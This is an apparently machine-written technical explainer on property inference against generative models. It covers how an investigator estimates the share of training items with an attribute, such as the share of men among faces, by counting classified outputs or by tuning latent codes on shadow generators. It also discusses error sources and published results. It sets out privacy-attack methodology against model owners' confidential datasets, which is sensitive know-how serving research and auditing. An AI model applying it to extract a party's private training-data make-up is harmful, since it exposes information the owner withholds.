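# Inferring the make-up of a training set by optimising a generative model's latent inputs

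## What can be inferred about a training set, and with what access

Property inference means estimating a fact about a machine-learning model's whole training set from the model, without seeing the data. The fact is usually a share, such as the percentage of faces in the set that belong to men. Researchers first studied the problem for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and later for generative models, which produce new images or records resembling their training data. Because of this resemblance, a generative model's outputs reflect the make-up of its training set, whether or not the owner wants to reveal it.

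### Generators, latent codes and priors

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of generative model that matters most here. A GAN consists of two neural networks. One of them, the generator G, turns a list of numbers, the latent code z, into a single output G(z). In one of the face generators described below, the code has 100 numbers and the picture has 12,288 (64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values each).

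The user of a generator normally draws the numbers in a code at random from a fixed distribution called the prior, which is usually Gaussian (a bell curve). Nobody assigns a meaning to the individual numbers. Each new draw produces a new face. In the standard design, the code is the only source of randomness, so a generator always produces the same face from the same code. A generator with different training produces a different face from that code.

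Training pits the generator against the second network, the discriminator D, which takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. In symbols, D's weights move to raise, and G's weights to lower, the quantity

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, over training images x in the first term and over codes z from the prior in the second. The trainer alternates between the two networks: a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones serve to update D, and then a new batch of codes serves to update G. G's own update uses no real image at all. Everything it picks up about the data reaches it through D, which developers normally throw away once training ends.

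In theory, this procedure should reproduce the share of men in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with the best possible D, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the distribution of G's outputs. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the ideal generator matches the data in every respect, including the share of men. The proof assumes a network of unlimited capacity, and real GANs fall short of this ideal. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) points out that they often fail to generate anything resembling some of their training samples, a fault known as mode dropping. A generator that drops bearded faces, for example, will understate the share of men. The outputs therefore give only an estimate of the training share, and experiments are needed to measure its error.

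### Shares and single records

Let f(x) equal 1 if item x has the attribute of interest and 0 if it does not. For a training set of N items, the property is

P = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)] / N

so a set of 40,000 faces that includes 12,000 men has P = 30%. Other facts about a training set can count as properties too. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, inferred the average number of connections per node in a graph, for instance. Work on generators has mostly kept to shares.

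Inferring the make-up of a training set differs from membership inference, which is deciding whether one particular record was in the set. Suri and Evans give an example of each. Someone who can tell that a given person's record was in a training set of diabetes patients learns that person's diagnosis. Working out what proportion of a smile detector's training photographs showed women reveals something about how the developer put the data together, but nothing about any one woman.

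Membership inference and property inference also work for different reasons. Membership inference relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to reproduce its training items too closely. Chen and colleagues attacked GANs trained on up to 512 celebrity-face images and scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the attack weakened as the training set grew. Property inference works without memorised records because the generator copies the distribution of its training data, which a larger training set tends to help it do. Collecting more data to protect individuals is therefore unlikely to hide the share of records with a given property.

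Terminology in this area is inconsistent. "Attribute inference" normally means guessing a missing field in one person's record, but Suri and Evans note that some earlier papers used it for property inference. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) distinguishes the two but describes a case where they coincide. In federated learning, many devices train a model together without pooling their data. If one device is a phone that holds only its owner's health measurements, a fact about the phone's training set is also a fact about the owner.

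Models are meant to capture the statistics of their training data, as Suri and Evans acknowledge, so it is not obvious why inferring the share of training data with some property should count as a leak. They measure leakage with a game in which a trainer picks at random between two candidate distributions and trains a model on a sample from the chosen one. The candidates might be company emails of which 80% are negative in tone and company emails of which 50% are. The investigator examines the model and guesses which distribution was used. The investigator's advantage is the difference between how often they name a distribution when it is the true one and how often they name it when it is not, so blind guessing scores zero. The advantage measures how much the model reveals about its training distribution, but not whether the owner wanted to keep that information private.

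*Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) first applied property inference to generators. It requires that the owner does not intend to share the property and that the property is unrelated to the model's purpose. The second condition is doubtful for a generator, because its purpose is to reproduce a distribution, so the owner's intention seems the better test.

Suri and Evans infer properties of the distribution from which the training set was drawn, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate the share of examples with a given property in the training set itself. This distinction hardly matters for large sets. If a population is evenly split, the share in a random sample of 40,000 typically differs from 50% by about a quarter of a percentage point (one standard deviation), and the share in a sample of 3,000 by about 0.9 points.

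### Two levels of access

An investigator's options depend on what the model's owner exposes. Chen and colleagues sorted access to GANs into four levels, and Zhou and colleagues adopted the two that reveal the least.

With output-only access, which both papers call the "full black-box" setting, the investigator receives outputs but cannot choose the latent codes that produce them. An online service gives its customers this kind of access if it keeps the model on its own servers and returns a new face at each request.

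Under latent-input access, the "partial black-box" setting, the investigator chooses the latent codes and receives the matching outputs but still cannot see the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues describe a plausible case in which a developer retains the generator but lets users control its output by changing the latent code, as in software for editing facial attributes. A slider for age moves the code along one direction only, so an editing tool gives full latent-input access only if it accepts a complete code.

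The two higher levels of access are the published generator, including its parameters, and the generator together with its discriminator. Anyone who downloads a generator can also choose its latent inputs, so methods designed for latent-input access work at both levels.

Latent-input access includes everything that output-only access offers, since the investigator can always draw codes from the prior, and it also lets the investigator choose codes deliberately. Zhou and colleagues send the generator an optimised code set, a fixed group of codes that they tune beforehand on substitute models so that the outputs reveal the property. For membership inference, Chen and colleagues found that control over the codes made their attack stronger against every GAN they tried. Testing for a single record requires a search for the output closest to it, and choosing codes makes that search far more efficient.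 This benefit may not extend to estimating a share, which requires a representative sample of outputs, because random codes already supply one.

### Who would want the answer

An auditor who suspects that a dataset is skewed might try to infer its make-up. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, lists bias detection among the benefits of this kind of inference and mentions the fraction of women among the software engineers described in the training data. Inference is useful only when the owner will not open the data, because otherwise counting is easier and exact. An auditor who cares only about what users see, and not about the data itself, can just examine the generator's outputs.

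Competitors have a commercial motive to infer the make-up of a training set. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) imagined a speech recogniser that outperforms its rivals although all of them run the same published algorithms, so its advantage must come from the training data. A rival who learned that most of the recordings came from women, or from people with marked accents, would have a good idea of what to collect. Zhou and colleagues similarly say that datasets for GANs are expensive to gather, and regard extracting a dataset's make-up as a violation of the owner's intellectual property.

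A data owner can run the inference on a model before releasing it, to find out what a stranger would learn. Suri and Evans give the example of a lender whose loan-scoring model might reveal what proportion of its historical records belong to people of a particular race. An owner might also suspect that somebody else has trained a generator on their collection, but a matching proportion is poor evidence of this, since many face collections are 40% male. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) proposes a better test, set membership inference, which a regulator can use to check whether a whole group of records was used in training.

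### From classifiers to generators

Ateniese and colleagues carried out the first property inference, on classifiers whose internals they could read in full. They built many training sets, some with a given property and some without, and trained a classifier on each. They wrote out each classifier's internal values as lists of numbers and trained a meta-classifier on these lists to tell the two groups apart. The meta-classifier could then predict whether a new target classifier's training set had the property.

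In one experiment, Ateniese and colleagues trained 70 classifiers of network traffic, half on web traffic that went only to Google's search engine and half on web traffic with no Google searches. The classifiers were support vector machines, which store some of their training points, and the meta-classifier labelled about 96% of those stored points correctly. This all-or-nothing contrast makes the problem about as easy as it gets. Ateniese and colleagues concede that their training sets were strongly biased and that a commercial product would be unlikely to use such classifiers.

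Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*, extended the approach to neural networks, again by reading the model's weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two neurons along with their connections rearranges the list of weights without changing the function the network computes. This makes it hard for a meta-classifier to compare networks, so Ganju and colleagues represented each network in a form that ignores the order. From a classifier that recognises smiling faces, they could infer the relative attractiveness of the people in its training set.

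Zhou and colleagues credit this work with the first property inference attack on classifiers, but Ateniese and colleagues had described one five years earlier. In *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, a master's thesis on the same attack, Ganju (2018) claims more narrowly and accurately to be the first to study property inference on deep neural networks.

With generators, the investigator can work from the model's samples instead of decoding its weights. A property classifier labels each sample as having the attribute or not, and the investigator counts the labels. The answer is also finer-grained, since Zhou and colleagues estimate a percentage, whereas Ganju and colleagues' meta-classifier chose between two options. Zhou and colleagues score their estimate by its absolute error, the distance from the true share in percentage points. Researchers have since studied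 the same question in diffusion models and language models, as *QuanText* (2026) describes.

### The five tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on five tasks, T1 to T5. The latent dimension in the table is how many numbers one latent code contains, and the last column gives the size of each target generator's training set.

| Task | Data | Property | GAN | Latent dimension | Training-set size |
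|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | CelebA, celebrity faces | Share of men | WGANGP | 100 | 40,000 |
| T2 | AFAD, Asian faces | Share of men | PGGAN | 512 | 10,800 |
| T3 | AFAD, ages 18–20 and 30–39 only | Share aged 18–20 | PGGAN | 512 | 10,800 |
| T4 | MNIST, handwritten 0s and 1s | Share of 0s | DCGAN | 100 | 3,000 |
| T5 | US Census Income records | Share earning over $50,000 | TGAN | 200 | 4,200 |

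DCGAN is an early image GAN with convolutional layers. WGANGP adds a penalty term that stabilises training, and PGGAN starts with tiny images and raises the resolution during training. TGAN produces table rows instead of images. The images are small, 64 by 64 pixels in T1 to T3 and 32 by 32 in T4.

For each task, Zhou and colleagues split the source data into three non-overlapping parts. They drew the target generators' training sets from one part and the shadow generators' training sets from another, and trained the property classifier on the third. Shadow generators are substitutes that an investigator trains on data with a known property. In each target and shadow training set, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70% of the items had the attribute. They trained eight target generators and 20 shadow generators at each percentage, which gives 40 targets and 100 shadows per task, and 700 GANs across the five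 tasks.

Because the five shares span a narrow range, guessing 50% every time without looking at a generator would give an average absolute error of only 12 points, with errors of 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points at the individual shares. An average error close to 12 is therefore little evidence that a method has extracted any information from the generator.

The 40 target generators in a task are not independent of one another either, because their training sets overlap. CelebA has a little over 200,000 images. Setting aside 82,000 for the property classifier and splitting the rest evenly between targets and shadows leaves roughly 60,000 for T1's target training sets. Any two sets of 40,000 drawn from these must share at least 20,000 images. The method may well err in the same direction on generators that share at least half their training data, so the spread of errors across the 40 could understate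 how far off it would be on a generator with unrelated training data.

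## Estimating the share from random outputs

The simplest way to estimate a training share is to collect random outputs from the generator and count. This needs only output-only access and takes four steps:

1. Draw n latent codes, z₁ to zₙ, from the prior. With output-only access, the owner's service does this out of sight.
2. Run the generator on each code to get n outputs.
3. Use a property classifier c to label each output 1 (attribute present) or 0 (absent).
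4. Take the mean of the n labels as the estimate of the training share:

q̂ = [c(G(z₁)) + c(G(z₂)) + … + c(G(zₙ))] / n

*QuanText* describes this as the typical attack on both GANs and diffusion models. Some kinds of data don't need a classifier. A generated table row has a column for sex or age, so the investigator can read the value directly. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) computes the density and average number of connections per node directly from generated graphs. Outputs are also usually plentiful, as *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi, 2025) notes that most synthetic-data services let users request thousands or millions of samples.

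The estimate can go wrong in three places. Let P be the training share, as before, and let p be the share of the generator's outputs that really have the attribute. Let q be the share that the classifier would label positive if it saw an unlimited number of outputs. Then

q̂ − P = (q̂ − q) + (q − p) + (p − P)

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from the particular outputs drawn. The second is classifier error, and the third is the difference between the generator's outputs and its training set. Collecting more outputs shrinks only the first. These errors can also have opposite signs and cancel, so an accurate estimate for one generator doesn't prove that each error was small.

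### Sampling error

Suppose for now that the classifier is perfect, so that q = p. Each label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its squared distance from p is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second, which on average comes to

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of one label. The codes are independent draws, so the variances add up, and the sum of n labels has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore

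√[p(1 − p)/n]

For p = 50%, the formula gives an error of 5 percentage points at n = 100 and 1 point at n = 2,500. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs.

| Outputs (n) | Standard deviation at p = 50% | Standard deviation at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |
| 20,000 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

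About 95% of estimates fall within two standard deviations of p. Most papers on generators report the average absolute error, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. At n = 100, chance alone therefore produces an average error of 4 points.

The number of positive labels follows a binomial distribution, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the most commonly used model of sampling error in disease surveys. For rare attributes, it is better to calculate the error from this distribution than from the standard deviation. If none of 500 generated faces has a beard, the formula above wrongly gives an error of zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval, based on exact binomial probabilities, gives an upper limit of about 0.7%. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) recommend this interval in *How I Met Your Bias* for shares measured on diffusion models.

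Zhou and colleagues varied the number of outputs from 4 to 65,536. For T2 generators whose training faces were half male, the average error fell from 17.8 points with four outputs to 3.7 points with 1,024. Chance alone gives an average error of 18.75 points with four outputs, enough to explain all of the error at that size, but only about 1.2 points with 1,024. The rest must come from the classifier and the generator, so a bigger sample would not remove it.

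### Correcting for the classifier

Classifier errors do not average out, but an investigator who knows how often they occur can correct for them. Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, the fraction of outputs with the attribute that it labels positive. Let t be its specificity, the fraction of outputs without the attribute that it labels negative. Positive labels then come partly from correct detections and partly from false alarms:

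q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + t − 1)/(s + t − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the estimator fails when s + t = 1. Such a classifier labels outputs positive at the same rate whether or not they have the attribute, so its labels carry no information about it.

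Take a classifier with s = t = 80% and a generator whose faces are 30% male. It correctly labels 80% of the men (24% of all faces) and wrongly labels 20% of the women as men (14% of all faces). The observed rate is 38%, and the correction recovers the truth:

(0.38 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.18/0.60 = 30%

At a true share of 70%, the same classifier would give an estimate of 62%. At 50%, it would give exactly 50% because the two kinds of mistake cancel, so a test on a balanced generator would not reveal this kind of error.

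The correction increases the sampling error by dividing it by s + t − 1, here 0.6. With 2,500 outputs and an observed rate of 38%, the standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.6 points. The investigator also has only estimates of s and t. If the real specificity in the example were 78%, the observed rate would be 39.4% and the "corrected" share 32.3%, and generating more outputs would not reveal the mistake. Most of the usual confidence intervals don't account for the uncertainty in s and t. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four methods. Three treat s and t as known, while the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's own, allows for the uncertainty but performs poorly.

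If the observed rate is lower than 1 − t, the corrected share is negative, which means either the sample is too small or the assumed rates do not fit these outputs.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested the correction on real generators. They had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on celebrity photographs, and 64.2% were women. A classifier with s = 94.7% and t = 98.3% put the share at 61.0%, which the correction raises to 63.8%. A weaker classifier, with s = 80.1% and t = 91.9%, gave 53.2%, 11 points too low. The correction brings this within 2 points of the true share. Teo and colleagues report a corrected value of 63.6%, although their published rates give 62.6% when put into the formula.

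They measured s and t on real photographs and found that the rates applied well to generated ones. They report errors as a fraction of the true share, so their "4.98%" for the first classifier is an error of 3.2 percentage points. Their figures need to be converted before they can be compared with those of Zhou and colleagues.

### Results on GANs

Zhou and colleagues applied the uncorrected procedure to their 40 target generators per task, with 20,000 random outputs from each. The average absolute error was 2.4 points on T1 (men among celebrity faces), 2.9 on T5 (high earners in census records) and 9.7 on T3 (18–20-year-olds among Asian faces). Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 12 points, so the procedure did well on T1 and T5 but only slightly better than guessing on T3.

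At this sample size, sampling error accounts for about 0.3 points, and classifier quality accounts for much more. The table compares the reported errors with those a classifier of the same accuracy would cause if the generator were perfectly faithful and the classifier made both kinds of mistake equally often.

| Task | Accuracy of the property classifier | Error expected from balanced mistakes | Reported error |
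|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | over 95% | under 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| T5 | over 86% | under 3.4 points | 2.9 points |
| T3 | about 80% | 4.8 points | 9.7 points |

Balanced mistakes could account for all of the error on T5 but only about half of it on T1 and T3. Unbalanced mistakes cause larger errors. A classifier with s = 70% and t = 90% also scores 80% on a balanced test set, but on generators with true shares of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, its estimates would be 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 points too low. The average error would be 10 points, close to the T3 figure. Zhou and colleagues published only overall accuracies, so we can't tell whether this happened. They did suspect something similar on T1 and T2, where the estimates were always worst for generators whose training data was 70% men. They suggest that the classifier recognised women better than men, so it missed more men as their share rose.

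If so, the correction would have removed most of the error, and the T3 result reflects the classifier more than the leak. A biased count can still be corrected if it rises steadily with the true share. Anyone reporting such an estimate should give the classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately, because accuracy alone doesn't determine the error.

The classifier's design also matters somewhat. Zhou and colleagues tried several network architectures on T1, and the average estimates for generators with 30% men ranged from 26% to 31%. They call this influence slight, but the lowest estimate is off by 4 percentage points, more than the average error on the task.

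The procedure extends to attributes with more than two values, since the investigator can count each label separately. Zhou and colleagues did this for a GAN that produced all ten handwritten digits and reported a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the inferred and true distributions. However, cosine similarity is not very sensitive to errors in individual shares. If each digit makes up 10% of the data, an estimate that is 1.4 percentage points too high for five digits and 1.4 points too low for the others still scores 0.99.

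### Borrowed classifiers

An investigator without data resembling the target's might download a ready-made classifier instead of training one. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two public gender classifiers, one trained on the IMDB-WIKI face collection and the other on a collection they call Audience. They also trained a digit classifier on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that shares no images with the MNIST digits of T4.

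The Audience classifier worked well on both gender tasks, and the EMNIST classifier gave fairly accurate estimates on T4. The IMDB-WIKI classifier failed on T2, the Asian faces. For generators with 30% men in their training data, its estimates averaged 59%.

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues ran the same classifier on the training photographs, and it labelled 56% of them as men. So 26 of the 29 points of error were present without the generator. The generator, the sampling and any difference in how the classifier handled generated faces together account for only about 3 points. The 56% figure also implies that the classifier had very low specificity. Even if it recognised every man, it must have labelled at least 37% of the women as men.

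An outside investigator cannot run this check, because it requires the training data. The classifier's accuracy on its own test set would not have revealed the problem either, because those photographs showed different people. The safest alternative is to label some of the generator's outputs by hand. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate s and t roughly for those outputs. With 500, the investigator could even skip the classifier and estimate the share directly from the labels, with a sampling error of 2.2 points. Hand labelling works only for attributes that people can judge by eye, and whether a face is 20 or 30 years old may not be one of them.

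### Results on diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image or record by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The numerical method that carries out these steps is the sampler, and one trained model can work with several. Hu and Pang (2023) applied the random-sampling procedure to diffusion models in *PriSampler*, which also proposes a defence.

Their results on tables are the most accurate. They trained TabDDPM, a diffusion model for tabular data, on census, banking and medical records and estimated 12 shares, ranging from 6% to 69%. The largest error was 1.7 percentage points and the average was about 0.5. They needed no classifier, which removes one of the three sources of error. Small errors in points can still matter for small groups. The three shares below 10% all came out too low, and the share of smokers was estimated at 7.8% instead of 8.8%, an underestimate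 of more than a tenth.

Hu and Pang trained 20 models on sets of celebrity face photographs, of which 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% showed men. They used four kinds of model (DDPM, VPSDE, SMLD and VESDE), which differ in how they add noise during training. The estimated share of men was off by 2.2 to 2.8 percentage points on average, depending on the sampler, and by 6.8 points at worst. Always guessing 30% would give an average error of 12 points, so the procedure works.

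The average errors by sampler are misleading as a ranking because they cover different sets of models. The PC sampler, which adds fresh noise during sampling, has the lowest average (2.2 points), but its average covers all 20 models, while the two deterministic samplers, ODE and DPM, ran on only ten. All three ran on the five DDPM models, where the average errors were 1.2 points for PC, 4.5 for ODE and 4.0 for DPM. On the five VPSDE models, all three averaged close to 1 point.

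The share of men in a DDPM's output depends partly on how the owner samples from it, even when the trained model is the same. One model, with 20% men in its training set, produced 19.2% men with the PC sampler and 14.5% with the ODE sampler. The PC figures are all multiples of 0.2%, so they probably rest on only 500 images each, and any one of them could be off by a couple of points. But PC gave a higher share of men than ODE for all five models, by 4 points on average, which is too much for chance.

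Hu and Pang found that estimates became stable after about 500 outputs, for both tables and faces. This is because the sampling formula gives a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points at 500 outputs, which is about the size of the other errors. With more outputs, the other errors increasingly dominate.

They also found that the estimates were more accurate for better models. They took ten snapshots of one VPSDE model during training and measured each one's Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better. The error of the estimate fell as the FID fell, so an owner who improves a model's image quality also makes the share easier to infer. A larger training set did not make the estimate more accurate. With 30% men in the data, the estimate for DDPM models using the DPM sampler fell from about 29% to about 26% as the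 training set grew from 10,000 to 50,000 images.

Hu and Pang's last test used public models that other researchers had trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They reused their own classifiers, trained on celebrity faces, and report errors of at most 4 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that an investigator can manage with a pre-trained classifier, because FFHQ has no attribute labels and they took the classifier's count on the training photographs as the true share. Any mistake that the classifier makes equally on real and generated faces therefore cancels out. By the same measure, the IMDB-WIKI classifier on T2 would have scored an error of 3 points (59% against 56%), although its estimate was 29 points from the truth. The FFHQ test does show that these generators stayed close to their training data, but it doesn't show whether the classifiers were accurate.

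### How faithfully generators reproduce training shares

Measurements from 2025 of the generator's own error, p − P, give quite different answers for different models and attributes.

The most reassuring results come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025). *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* trained diffusion models on celebrity faces and generated 10,000 images at a time. It ran the same classifier on generated and real images, so that the classifier's errors would largely cancel, and compared the shares of about 40 attributes. For clear-cut attributes, such as being male or wearing glasses, the average shift between real and generated images fell to 0.71 points. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling, looking young or having a big nose, it never fell below 3.25 points. Fashion photographs showed the same pattern, with shifts of 0.98 points for clear-cut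 attributes and 4.73 for graded ones.

They trace the difference to the classifier's decision boundary, the score at which its label changes from no to yes. Suppose a generator makes every face look slightly younger. Many faces score close to the boundary for youth, so this small change moves a lot of them across it. Few faces score close to the boundary between male and female, so the same drift hardly changes the count. An investigator who can choose what to measure should therefore prefer attributes that divide the data cleanly. Someone who has to estimate a graded attribute should expect an error of several percentage points even from a good generator.

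GANs did worse than diffusion models in this study. BigGAN, a large image GAN, shifted attribute shares much more than the largest diffusion model, although the two scored about equally on a general measure of image quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only part of the variety in its data. A good quality score therefore does not guarantee faithful shares when comparing different kinds of models, even though the FID tracked the error across snapshots of Hu and Pang's one model.

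Random outputs from diffusion models can also give a badly wrong estimate. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained a series of diffusion models on celebrity faces, 41.7% of which were men. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages in which the network compresses an image into a more abstract form. The team generated 10,000 images, enough to keep sampling error to half a percentage point.

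| Encoding blocks | Share of men in the outputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.3% |
| 3 | 39.2% |
| 4 | 37.2% |
| 5 | 30.4% |
| 6 | 28.9% |

The deepest model understated the share of men by almost 13 points. Hakemi and colleagues argue that a more abstract representation blends neighbouring training examples together, and that the blend tends to resemble the majority. Parameter count was not the cause, since a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 40.9% men. Training sets of handwritten 6s and 9s in unequal numbers gave similar results. An investigator who can see only the outputs usually doesn't know how deep the network is, and with the deepest model would have reported 29% for a set that was 42% male.

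How the owner runs the model adds further uncertainty, as the DDPM results above suggest. Roos and colleagues studied this directly by changing only the sampling settings of trained diffusion models. They measured how often an image had the attribute that usually went with its class in the training data, such as the usual background colour for a given digit. The guidance scale controls how strongly the model favours images typical of the requested class. High guidance pushed the share above its level in the training data, while low guidance combined with few denoising steps pushed it below. For the image generator Stable Diffusion and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", changing only the number of steps moved the share of stereotypical images from 94.9% to 98.7%.

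Roos and colleagues argue that using a very large number of steps comes closest to the distribution the model learned. This helps an investigator who controls the settings, but someone who only receives images from a service has to accept whatever settings the owner chose for speed or looks.

GANs have a comparable setting called truncation, in which the user draws latent codes only from the centre of the prior. Like guidance, truncation gives cleaner but less varied images, so it can be expected to shift shares too, probably towards the majority. An investigator with access to the latent inputs can avoid this without any optimisation by drawing codes from the full prior. An investigator with access only to outputs may be getting truncated samples without knowing it.

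Text prompts create a similar problem because their wording can change the output share, leaving no single share to compare with the training set. When Teo and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photo with the face of "an individual", 18.6% of the faces were women's, compared with 54.8% for "a person".

Generators do not always exaggerate the majority, so an investigator cannot safely treat the estimate as a bound. The results of Hakemi and colleagues do fit a pattern of exaggeration, and so do most of Hu and Pang's, since 31 of their 40 estimates of the share of men were too low and men were never the majority. But Teo and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 and another face GAN, StyleSwin, were less skewed than the photographs they were trained on.

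The size of the error may be easier to predict for a given type of model. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training on celebrity faces with three random seeds, and the attribute shares generally settled at the same values each time. If a type of model shifts a share consistently, an investigator who knows which type was used could train shadow generators of that type, measure the shift and subtract it.

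## The auxiliary knowledge that optimisation needs

Shadow generators are useful for more than measuring how far a type of model shifts a share. Zhou and colleagues use them to optimise a set of latent codes, usually 100, hoping to estimate the share from far fewer outputs than random sampling needs. Counting random outputs requires little more than a property classifier, but the optimised method also requires everything in this table.

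| Requirement | Why the method needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the latent codes | The investigator has to send the target generator particular codes | Only random outputs are available, so the investigator can only count |
| The latent dimension | Each code must have the length that the target accepts | The target cannot process the codes |
| Auxiliary data with labels for the property | They supply training sets with a known share | There are no shadow generators to tune the codes on |
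| The target's architecture, training recipe and training-set size | Shadows should respond to a code much as the target does | The tuned codes may have no special effect on the target |
| A likely range for the share | The shadows should span the shares that the target might have | The investigator has to extrapolate |

The investigator must also be able to run the property classifier locally, because gradient descent works back through it to the codes.

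Someone with latent-input access usually knows the latent dimension, since an interface that accepts a complete code has to specify how many numbers it expects. Auxiliary data are harder to get. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) points out that any large labelled collection of photographs is enough to infer gender, but finding out whether a dataset includes a certain person requires photographs of that person. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic is all you need*, add that medical and financial records often have no comparable public dataset.

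Guépin and colleagues avoided the need for auxiliary data in membership inference by training the shadow models on the target's own outputs. Their attack was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and auxiliary data would have added 11.6 points. Using the same method to infer a share would be pointless, because it would take so many outputs that an investigator could estimate the share directly from them. The shadow training sets for T1, the celebrity-face task, need at least 28,000 different men and 28,000 different women, and counting the men and women in 56,000 outputs would give the share with a sampling error of about 0.2 points. *Correlation inference attacks against machine learning models* (2021) trained its shadow models on synthetic records instead of real data, but table rows are much easier to make up than photographs.

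Zhou and colleagues assume that the investigator knows the target's architecture and training algorithm, and suggest that existing attacks could recover these settings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, note that much of the "black-box" literature makes the same assumption, which Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, call unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues also match the size of the training set in every task, but don't list it as something the investigator must know. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, do list it. The investigator may well not know the size, because an owner who keeps a dataset private may also keep its size private.

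### Building the shadow training sets

Ideally, the shadow generators differ in the share and in nothing else. Suri and Evans describe the training distribution as a mixture of two parts:

p_α(x) = α · p(x | attribute present) + (1 − α) · p(x | attribute absent)

where α is the share. To build a training set of N items with share α, the investigator draws αN items at random from the auxiliary data with the attribute and (1 − α)N from the rest. A T1 set with 30% men has 12,000 men and 28,000 women. Setting N to the size of the target's training set removes one more difference between shadow and target.

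Resampling changes α without changing the two conditional distributions, but it does not hold other attributes constant. If the men in a collection are older than the women on average, a set with more men will also be older on average. Latent codes tuned on shadow models trained on such sets could track age as well as gender, and would then give misleading results for a target model whose owner had collected younger men.

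Two generators trained on the same share still differ, because training starts from random weights and uses random batches. Codes tuned on one generator per share could depend on quirks of those few networks. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 20 generators per share, each on its own random draw. Tuning the codes on all 100 at once favours what generators with the same share have in common. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) describes the same construction for classifiers, and *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes it for language models.

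Shadows should also match the target in quality. Zhou and colleagues checked this with the FID, the image-quality score on which lower is better. It averaged 33.6 for the T1 targets and 35.2 for their shadows, and the gap was about 2 points or less on every image task. To make the same comparison, an outside investigator would have to collect many outputs from the target, which uses up the queries that optimisation is supposed to save.

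The scarcer group limits the size of a resampled set. CelebA is about 40% male, so the 60,000 or so images available for T1's shadows would normally include about 24,000 men. A set of 40,000 that is 70% male needs 28,000 men. Zhou and colleagues must either have repeated images or reserved extra men for the shadow and target parts. Reserving them would have left the property classifier with training data only about a third male, which might explain why it seemed to recognise women better than men.

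On T4, the handwritten digits, repeating images looks unavoidable. The source data include about 14,700 0s and 1s, of which 8,800 went to the classifier, leaving just under 3,000 for the shadows. Without repeats, sets of 3,000 that range from 30% to 70% 0s need 2,100 examples of each digit, or 4,200 in all. Repeating images keeps the share correct, but the 20 generators at each share are then trained on much the same digits, so averaging over them reduces the randomness of training more than the randomness of the data.

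### Shadows that do not match the target

To find out how much the architecture and data matter, Zhou and colleagues chose shadow models that differed from the targets in both. For T1, where the targets were WGANGP generators trained on CelebA, they tuned the codes on PGGAN shadows trained on IMDB-WIKI. For T2, where the targets were PGGANs trained on the Asian faces of AFAD, they used WGANGP shadows trained on CelebA. Only the latent dimension had to match. In both tests they used the ready-made IMDB-WIKI gender classifier, which had misjudged the T2 faces when they counted random outputs.

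The average estimates stayed close to the true shares on T1 but not on T2. The T2 estimates did stay close to the shares obtained by running the classifier on the training photographs themselves, so the classifier probably caused the error. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method works without knowledge of the target's architecture or training data. As further support, they note that the results resemble those from applying the same classifier to random outputs.

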